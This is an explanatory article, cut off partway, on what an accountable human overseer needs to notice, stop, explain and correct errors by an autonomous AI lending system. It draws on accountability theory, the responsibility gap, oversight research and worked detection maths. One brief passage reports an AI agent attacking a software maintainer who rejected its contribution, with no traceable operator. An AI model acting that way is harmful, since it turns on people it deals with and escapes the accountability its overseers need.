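# What an accountable human overseer must be able to do after an AI system makes an error

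## What is the difference between a system's autonomy and a human's accountability?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people, called overseers, the job of watching AI systems, correcting them and answering for what they do. The job is hardest where a system acts before anyone looks. A bank's software can read a loan application, fetch the applicant's credit record, decide, and send the decision letter before any employee opens the file. If it wrongly refuses the loan, somebody at the bank has to explain why and put it right. Such a mistake is an AI error, meaning an output or action of an AI system that is wrong by the standards of its deployer (the organisation using the system), the deployer's customer or the law, whatever the cause.

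Autonomy is a property of a system, while accountability is something that one person or organisation owes to another. Giving a system more autonomy therefore doesn't transfer any accountability to it. A bank can give its software more autonomy by changing a setting, but the bank still has the same duty to answer to customers and regulators.

### A lender with a faulty data feed

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications a day. The system's inputs include credit utilisation, the share of a person's available credit that is in use, which comes from an outside supplier's data feed. One day the feed changes, and the system starts reading some applicants' utilisation as 0.9 when it is 0.3 and declining them.

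Nothing crashes, and the letters look like any other refusal letters. The refusals are still AI errors, even though the part of the system that turns a utilisation figure into a decision may be working as its builders intended, since an applicant who really was at 0.9 might deserve a refusal.

The lender employs reviewers who can open any application and reverse the system's decision, but the system issues its decisions without waiting for review. Reviewing 10,000 applications a day at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. So nearly all the decisions go out before any human has seen them.

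Lenders may come to depend on such feeds even more. In *From automation to autonomy*, Zhang and Garvey (2025) expect AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on other systems) to let banks reassess a customer's credit continuously from live transaction data, rather than at a single point in time as traditional scoring does.

### Autonomy is a design choice

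Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides and acts without a human approving each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose a system's autonomy deliberately, and that it is separate from capability, meaning how well the system performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a great deal if its task is narrow and nobody supervises it. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. One of their examples is an agent that runs all day in the background but can call only a calculator, which gives it high autonomy and little agency.

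The lender's system can do little more than approve or decline applications and send letters, but it does so thousands of times between human checks.

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machinery, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that regulation is based on. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who mostly watches. However, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs but not how much human involvement it requires.

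If a system's autonomy is a choice, someone made that choice. The lender could have used the same model to prepare recommendations for loan officers, but it let the model make the decisions instead. A board or a regulator can ask who made that choice and why.

### Accountability is a relation between people

Accountability is harder to define. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a reviewer who counted 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone. The most useful definition here comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treats accountability as a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, court, parliament or auditor, can question the actor and judge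 its explanation, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of the definition rules something out. If the lender published its refusal rate every morning, that would be transparency, and it might help a forum, but nobody in particular would have the standing to question the lender about the number. If the lender told its regulator everything but the regulator could do nothing about it, Bovens would not call that accountability either, because for him being held to account differs from merely providing information in that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen, the officials who hear complaints against institutions, often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

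He also separates accountability from control. Control is power over something, and people can exercise it in advance through orders, incentives or rules. Accountability is retrospective and works through explanation. The lender's overseers control a system and are accountable to people. An off switch gives a manager control, but it doesn't determine who may ask her why she left the system running.

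Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this to AI, using examples such as deciding who gets a bank loan. In his account, a human delegates a task to an AI, a forum asks for an explanation and gets a response, the two sides debate it, the forum judges and may impose a sanction, and somebody updates the AI. He adds the update because he thinks the process is meant to improve future conduct, with reward and punishment as the means. In his working version, the forum questions a party responsible for the AI rather than the AI itself.

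### Cause, blame and liability

The word "responsible" blurs several ideas that the lender's case pulls apart.

Causal responsibility concerns what produced the outcome. The refusals were caused in part by whoever changed the feed, whoever connected it to the system without a check on the incoming values, and the system itself. But something can cause a loss without being accountable for it, as a storm does.

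Philosophers usually tie moral blame to what a person knew and could control. An engineer who changed the feed exactly as the specification required is part of the cause but may not deserve blame. Some philosophers worry that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap" in which nobody has the knowledge and control that blame requires.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The law can impose it without personal fault, in which case a lender may owe compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

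Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who has the right to ask, and who can judge it and impose consequences. If the manager in charge of automated lending was on holiday when the feed changed and had no part in the change, she may be blameless and may personally owe no one any money. She must still account to the board for what happened. Being accountable does not by itself make her guilty, and the board may conclude that she did everything anyone could have asked of her.

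Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that an AI system cannot answer for itself, because nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse. They compare being accountable to being a company director, which takes more than expertise. An institution has to appoint the person, and it appoints those it expects to be able to do the job. They also argue that some arrangements leave nobody able to fill the accountable role. They used a 20-question test to check OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for conditions that put accountability out of reach, and found 17 of the 20. In one public incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the human operating it.

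*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws a different lesson from such cases. It argues that it would be useful to be able to hold the AI itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable, because an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind shell companies. That worry is reasonable for ownerless agents, but it hardly applies to a lender, which has a name, an address and assets, and which chose to use the system.

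### Four levels of human involvement

Financial regulators have their own scale of human involvement. On 25 May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued a supervisory toolkit for AI in capital markets. The toolkit is non-binding, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes, and it covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents. A bulletin on Mondaq, a website for legal briefings, sets out the toolkit's four levels of human involvement. IOSCO did not write them for consumer lending, but they are easy to apply there. The second column of the table below paraphrases IOSCO's definitions, and the last two columns apply them to the lender.

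| Level | What the system may do | What people at the lender do | What they have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in control | Makes a recommendation but cannot act on it | Decide each application, using the recommendation or ignoring it | Each decision |
| Human in the loop | Acts only if a human approves | Approve or reject each proposed decision | Each approval, and whether reviewers had the time and information to give it properly |
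| Human on the loop | Acts unless a human disapproves | Watch, and step in when something looks wrong | Whether anyone could have noticed the error and stepped in |
| Human out of the loop | Acts without human involvement | Set limits and test beforehand, check results afterwards | The choice to run the system this way, and the limits, tests and checks |

The biggest practical change is from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because it changes what happens when a human does nothing. With a human in the loop, an application waits until a reviewer acts on it, while with a human on the loop, the system sends the refusal unless a reviewer intervenes. The invented lender would probably say it has humans on the loop because its reviewers can overrule the system, but they are out of the loop for the great majority of its 10,000 daily decisions.

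Moving back up the table to put a reviewer in the loop might not have protected the applicants. The reviewer would have seen a utilisation of 0.9, which is a possible number, and could easily have approved the refusal. IOSCO warns, in passages Mondaq quotes, that human overseers are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Some regulators now doubt that oversight should focus on checking each output. The Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports executives at the Bank of England and IOSCO as saying that firms using generative AI should allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

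So the human's work moves from single decisions to the arrangements that produce them. The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece from the professional body for investment analysts, describes the same shift in fund management. When a portfolio manager places a trade, the decision to examine is the trade itself, but when an agent rebalances the portfolio overnight, it is the design of the system, including its thresholds, limits and rules for calling a human. The piece also warns of "governance drift", in which a firm loosens the limits to reduce human overrides and never tightens them again. A lender could move from the second row of the table to the fourth in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

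The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, spoke to practitioners for its *AI in Trading* (2026) and found that trading systems that use AI are not fully autonomous and remain subject to human supervision and intervention.

### Who at the lender has to answer?

"The human" in phrases like "human in the loop" may be any of several people, and they can do very different things.

The front-line reviewer checks applications one at a time and can reverse a refusal, but she probably has no authority to shut off a data feed. The accountable manager may never open an application, but he decides how much autonomy the system has, how many reviewers to hire and what tests a new feed must pass, and he answers to the board. Holding the reviewer accountable for the feed would mean asking her to explain decisions the manager made.

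Regulators tend to start with the firm, which deals with the customer and has the money to compensate her. Under the Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector*, firms remain accountable for meeting their legal and regulatory duties when they use AI. IOSCO likewise holds firms responsible for the services they provide, whatever the technology. The outside supplier of the data has a contract with the lender but may have no dealings with the applicant. The lender can demand answers, and perhaps money, from the supplier, but referring the applicant to the supplier does not end the lender's own responsibility to her.

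Bovens uses "the problem of many hands" to describe the general difficulty that so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to work out who should answer for it. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without having to identify individuals. It can hold the person at the top responsible, who then takes the blame for everyone below, whether or not they deserve it. It can hold any member responsible for what the whole body did, which he thinks suits only special cases such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each individual by what he or she contributed. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it needs the most evidence, because the forum has to find out who did what.

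According to the CFA Institute piece, a researcher at the fund manager Two Sigma altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The firm was held accountable for letting this happen, and in January 2025 it settled charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a total of $90 million.

Excuses are also easier to make when many people are involved. Nguyen and colleagues list bugs and scapegoating among the familiar barriers to accountability for AI. The lender could blame the broken feed as if that were a full explanation, and it could discipline a reviewer who had upheld a few of the bad refusals on appeal.

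### What the lender will have to answer

Bovens also describes a problem of "many eyes". An organisation usually answers to several forums at once, and they want different information and judge by different criteria. A loan applicant cares about her own file. She is a weak forum on her own because she can ask questions but impose few consequences, though her questions carry more weight when an ombudsman or a court takes them up. The board wants to know the scale of the damage and whether it has stopped. The regulator will look at what the lender had in place before anything went wrong.

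The customer would ask:

- Why did you turn me down?
- What figure did you use for my credit utilisation, and where did you get it?
- Can a person look at my application again, and can that person change the result?
- If you were wrong, what will you do about the loan I had to take elsewhere at a higher rate?

The board would ask:

- Is it still happening?
- When did it start, and how did we find out?
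- How many people did we wrongly refuse, and how sure are we of that number?
- Who decided that the system could decline people without anyone's approval, and what evidence did they have that this was safe?
- Do any of our other systems use the same feed?

The regulator would ask:

- Which named person is accountable for this system?
- What had that person done to prevent an error like this, or to catch it early?
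- Can you show us what the system received, which version was running and what it did in each case?
- Did the reasons in your refusal letters match what really produced the refusals?
- Who had the power to stop the system, and how long did they take to use it?
- Have you found everyone affected, and what have you done for them?

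## What must a person know and control before it is fair to hold them accountable?

The lender can meet the regulator's demand for a named person by choosing someone, but it is harder to decide whether holding that person accountable is fair. Most people think it wrong to hold someone accountable for harm she could neither foresee nor prevent, and some philosophers think that AI systems are making such harm more common.

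### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias makes the best-known version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operator has control because she learns what to expect from the operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge. Sometimes nobody has control. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

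Matthias argues that learning systems make such cases common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between different courses of action.
2. A learning system changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
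3. People often cannot supervise the system as it works, because it is too fast for them or has information they lack.
4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control.
5. So it is unfair to hold anybody responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. The wait need not be a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, and he concludes that people must find some way to deal with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

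*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. It argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But complete control is a much stricter test than Matthias's. Hospital directors and ships' captains are accountable for much that they don't completely control.

The argument also fits the lender less well than it first appears to, because a person can foresee a kind of error without being able to predict the particular one. Anyone who works with outside data knows that feeds change. The lender could have compared each day's figures with the previous day's before acting on them, even though nobody there could have predicted that the feed would turn 0.3 into 0.9 for certain applicants on a certain day. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the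 maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

The gap would be more plausible if the system retrained itself every night. Suppose that after a year of small changes, each of which passed careful tests, it began to refuse loans to a group of people who would have repaid them. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that.

### Meaningful human control

One reply is to design systems so that the gap doesn't arise. "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that humans keep control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since she may lack the information or the options to make a difference. They also argue that she doesn't have to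 be close to the action, because someone who decided months earlier how and where to use a system may have more of the relevant kind of control than someone watching a screen.

They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it mistook for a wolf.

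The lender refuses people at 0.9 because heavy borrowers are less likely to repay. To apply the tracking condition, we ask whether the system would have treated an applicant differently if her borrowing had been different. After the feed changed, the system refused some people regardless of how much they borrowed, so in those cases it no longer tracked the lender's reasons.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Similarly, the manager's responsibility for the refusals may trace back to when he approved the feed without asking how anyone would notice a change.

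One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. They think this leaves a responsibility gap. At the lender, the engineers might know that nobody checks the incoming values but assume that the manager has accepted the risk, while the manager accepts responsibility for the system but assumes that the engineers check the values.

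Their account explains how an organisation can avoid the situation Matthias describes. It doesn't refute him, because it implies that the gap is real wherever an organisation fails to do so. They also point out that meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct, because people can keep a system under control and use it for bad ends.

### Can someone have to answer without being to blame?

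Another reply is to accept that nobody may be to blame and ask what follows. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible, but "responsible" can mean several things. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a typology by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

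Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. He notes that calling someone responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that other people may rightly resent or praise her. Someone can owe an explanation without deserving resentment, like the manager who was on holiday when the feed changed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same separation in European law. The EU's AI Act requires the deployer to put human oversight in place as a safeguard. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides how to use personal data is accountable, and it remains accountable when a reviewer clicks "approve". The book offers this as a proposition and adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the firm behind an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

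This reply works well for the duty to explain but less well for punishment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal responsibility without matching control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Even a duty to explain can't be fulfilled if the manager has no means of finding out what happened. A role can settle who has to answer, but the person in it still needs certain powers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

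Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The reviewer has this power over any refusal she opens, but not over the feed. The manager can order the system off, but Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, as causal power. If only an outside software company can carry out his order, and it closes at weekends, his order is a pseudo-option from Friday evening to Monday morning.

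Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. To catch the error, the reviewer would need something to compare the 0.9 with, such as the applicant's figure from the previous month. The manager could act on much less information. A sharp rise in refusals after a change to the feed would be reason enough to pause, even if he didn't know the cause.

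Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom can both take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The lender's reviewer, at five minutes per application, would check 96 applications in an eight-hour shift. Studies have found mixed results on how well people catch errors in such work.

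An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests at stake. If the lender pays its reviewer for each file she closes, she has a reason not to examine each one closely. Accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a bad output stand if she doubts that she could justify the override.

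On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the reviewer could not have known that the figure was wrong, she is not to blame for approving the refusal, but she was also not an effective safeguard against this error. The lender therefore cannot tell the regulator that she was an effective check and also excuse the failure by saying that nobody in her position could have spotted the error.

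Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each is enough. A real dispute between the lender and its regulator would probably be about where to set those thresholds.

### Being able to act, and having something worth doing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions with a framework that divides the power to intervene into two parts. Oversight capability is whether the person has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation, and can coordinate with others who share the job. Intervention feasibility is whether an action is available, whether it would address the risk, how much effort and money it would take, and what new risks it would create.

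The lender's manager might be capable of stopping the system, with the authority to switch it off and the knowledge of when he should, and still find it barely feasible. Switching it off would leave a few reviewers with 10,000 applications a day, and people who urgently need loans would wait for weeks, so he would hesitate, perhaps for too long. If the lender had prepared a way to hold back refusals while approvals continued, the manager could act at once.

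Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone reviews results in bulk and changes the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The reviewer works in the real-time layer, but the faulty feed would be easiest to see in the systemic layer. She needs a way to report a suspicion, and someone must be responsible for receiving it.

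They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that two formally appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template can expose a bad plan, though it doesn't show whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

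### An experiment on choice and felt responsibility

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to an overseer's sense of responsibility when software narrows her choices. Its 274 participants each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In every video the drone got into trouble and an alarm sounded. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

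The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

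People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference among the groups with two, four and six options. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The one-option group also made better and faster decisions than the others, while cutting the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. So in this task, the software improved safety only when it left the human nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human at all in such a case.

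The paper is inconsistent on whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

The participants were not professional overseers, and nothing real was at stake. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. This difference matters for the tenth video, where nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had several useless buttons held themselves more responsible than people who had one. Some had also crashed the drone in earlier videos, which may have influenced their ratings, but the result suggests that the appearance of a choice may be enough to make people feel responsible. A loan reviewer with buttons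 marked "uphold" and "reverse" might feel the same about an error she had no way to see.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the expense of the nearest person.

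Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported human error. A presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and because that one stayed full, they got it wrong. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose clogging began the accident, but chose to keep the reactor running.

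Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, including shutting off the pumps, but argues that these followed from decisions by designers, managers and regulators, who were not blamed. Acknowledging the mistakes makes her argument harder to rebut, because an investigator can nearly always find something that the nearest human did wrong.

The lender hires reviewers because its policy promises human review, but it gives them five minutes a file and no way to check the utilisation figure. When the error is discovered, a reviewer's name is on some of the refusals. Disciplining her is easy and looks like accountability, but it gives the lender less reason to fix the feed. The drone experiment suggests she may even agree that it was her fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a reviewer who had 300 proposals a day to check, and treats that reviewer's approvals as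 evidence that the oversight design had failed.

Choosing someone more senior doesn't automatically solve the problem. An executive with "AI accountability" in their job title but no engineers, no budget and no authority to switch anything off would still be blamed for errors they could do little to prevent or correct.

### Why name someone in advance?

All this is a strong case against blaming the nearest human after something has gone wrong, but a weaker one against naming an accountable person before the system starts. Someone who knows she will have to answer for a system has a reason to demand the powers she would need, and she can demand them while the lender still wants her signature.

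Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar duty for pilots. Before a flight, a pilot should check whether the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do, or have someone check for him. If he doesn't, and the aircraft's systems later prevent him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he did check, but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility may trace back to the designers. They add that designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

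The lender's manager can do the same before launch by asking who would tell him if the feed changed, whether he could stop the refusals at night, and whether the records would show what the system had received. If the lender won't give him what he asks for, he can turn down the post or object in writing, and the board will then have to explain its decision. UK regulators similarly judge senior managers by whether they took reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

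Naming someone also prevents responsibility from becoming too diffuse to be effective, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns can happen with autonomous agents. If everyone at the lender shares responsibility for the feed, perhaps nobody will check it.

Some evidence suggests that overseers would ask for the right things. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants wanted a clear understanding of their role and more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions. The workshops were small and had nothing at stake, and they don't show that an employer would grant such requests.

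The argument for naming an accountable person in advance works only if that person can refuse the role. A front-line reviewer who refuses will lose her job, so naming her in advance gives her a warning but no bargaining power. The lender should name the manager as accountable for the system as a whole. The reviewer should answer only for how carefully she handled her files, given the time and information she had.

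### What the overseer needs after an error

The table below turns the conditions into tasks for the lender. The manager doesn't have to do each task himself, but he must be able to get it done. Authority gives him causal power, information and skill give him epistemic access, and time helps protect his self-control. Fitting intentions have no column because they matter to every task and depend largely on whether the lender rewards or punishes people for stopping a profitable system. The times are rough judgements for this invented case, not legal deadlines.

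| Task | Authority | Information | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | To set alarms, and to require the supplier to announce changes to its feed | Daily refusal rates, the usual range of incoming figures, complaints and successful appeals | Telling a faulty input from a real change in the applicants | Regular hours set aside for looking at trends as well as single files |
| Stop | To suspend refusals, or the whole system, without first asking permission | Which decisions depend on the feed, and what a pause would do to waiting applicants | Choosing a pause that ends the harm without causing worse | Minutes or hours, since the system handles another 10,000 applications each day |
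| Reconstruct | To preserve the lender's records and obtain the supplier's | The inputs, system version, output and human interventions for each decision, with times | Reading logs and following a figure back to its origin | Days, with engineers released from other work |
| Explain | To question engineers and suppliers, and to speak for the lender | The factors that really produced the refusals | Describing a technical cause so that an applicant or a board member can question it | Enough to test an explanation before giving it |
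| Correct | To reverse decisions, pay compensation and order repairs | Everyone affected, and the right figure for each of them | Judging credit applications afresh, and testing that the repair works | Soon enough that a reversed refusal is still useful to the applicant |
| Report | To go directly to the board and the regulator | What happened, how many people it affected and what is still unknown | Separating established facts from guesses, and knowing which rules apply | A prompt first report, with corrections as the facts come in |

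## How does an overseer learn of an error and stop it?

Suppose the lender normally refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 daily applicants, and the faulty feed makes it refuse another 50 who should have received a loan. The error affects only 0.5% of decisions, and the 50 mistaken refusal letters go out among 3,000 that the lender would defend. The error harms another 50 people every day until somebody notices it.

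### How errors come to light

The lender could learn of the error from a sample of reviewed files, the later outcomes of its loans, alarms on its data, complaints, or outside reports.

Reviewing a random sample can turn up errors that nobody thought to look for. It is slow when errors are rare, and it depends on reviewers recognising an error when they see one.

Outcome monitoring compares decisions with what happened afterwards. The lender finds out that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, perhaps months later, but it never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid, so outcome monitoring is nearly useless for detecting wrong refusals. The lender could approve a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay, but some would default and end up worse off than if it had refused them.

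Drift is a change in the data a system receives, or in how well that data predicts results. A drift alarm compares recent figures with those from an earlier period, and may miss a fault that affects few people. If the utilisation recorded for 50 of 10,000 applicants changes from 0.3 to 0.9, the average rises by only 0.003. Fifty more refusals would raise the refusal rate from 30% to 30.5%, but the daily number of refusals typically varies by about 46 in either direction by chance, so the increase would not stand out. Over ten days the excess would be 500, against typical chance variation of about 145, so an alarm could detect it, but only after that delay.

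Complaints come from people who know their own finances, but an applicant who doesn't know what figure the lender used has little reason to dispute it. Even if five of the 50 complain each day, five different employees may treat the complaints as separate disputes. The lender has to count complaints by subject to see that they are all about utilisation.

Staff can also sense that something is wrong. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes a firm's culture as an unofficial early warning system that will probably weaken as staff become more remote from AI decisions. A loan officer who had to refuse three good customers in one morning might have called the data supplier. At the lender, nobody has that experience because the system handles the refusals.

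Outside reports may come from the supplier, a journalist, a regulator or another lender that uses the same feed. The supplier may know the exact cause, but the lender can't control when the supplier reports it. A contract that requires advance notice of changes would help, but only with changes the supplier knows about.

Finding no errors with these methods is only weak evidence that the system works. KVIA's *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot* (2026) covers a survey by Sinch of more than 500 financial services leaders. Nearly 70% of organisations that had deployed AI in customer communications had pulled it back at least once. The article says a low rate could indicate poor monitoring. The exact figure deserves some caution because Sinch sells communications technology and has a commercial interest in the subject.

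### How long does random review take?

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen files include at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the lender's reviewers check 60 files a day, which takes five hours at five minutes each. If *p* is 0.005, their chance of seeing an error on a given day is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%, so they would see nothing wrong on roughly three days out of four.

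An overseer needs to review about 598 files to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That takes ten days, and by then the lender has wrongly refused about 500 people.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they will spot an error in just 0.25% of files and will need to read about 1,197. That takes twenty days, during which 1,000 people are wrongly refused. Reviewers may recognise fewer than half of the errors this fault causes, and reading more files hardly helps if they can't tell a wrong 0.9 from a right one.

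A reviewer may also reverse one bad refusal, assume it was a one-off and open the next file without finding the fault that caused it. To find the fault, somebody has to ask where the 0.9 came from.

### Looking where the error is likely to be

The lender would do better to choose files more carefully than to hire the six or seven full-time reviewers it would need to read 598 files in a day. All 50 errors are refusals, so reviewers looking for wrong refusals can skip the approvals. They can narrow the search further to refused applicants whose recorded utilisation has risen by more than 0.5 since the previous month. If there are 100 such applicants on an ordinary day, the fault raises the number to 150, and one in three of their refusals is wrong.

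| Where reviewers take their files from | Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance, if reviewers recognise every error | Files needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| The 3,050 refusals | 1.6% | 182 | 364 |
| The 150 refusals with a large jump in utilisation | 33% | 8 | 17 |

Reviewing eight files takes 40 minutes. Reviewers are also more likely to recognise these errors because they can see the previous month's figure. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system's behaviour against relevant benchmarks, and that figure is the benchmark here.

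The lender may not need to open a file, because the number of jumps can trigger an alarm. If the number normally varies by about 10 from day to day, a rise from 100 to 150 would be obvious on the first day. The lender could also check the feed each morning against people whose utilisation it already knows.

Targeted monitoring works only for faults that somebody has anticipated. If the supplier had overstated certain people's borrowing for years, a check for sudden jumps would miss the error. So the lender should keep some random review, but shouldn't rely on random review to catch a broken feed.

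### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An alarm is also useless if nobody reads it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software failure that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

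Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In the days before the failure, it began installing new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. During the installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

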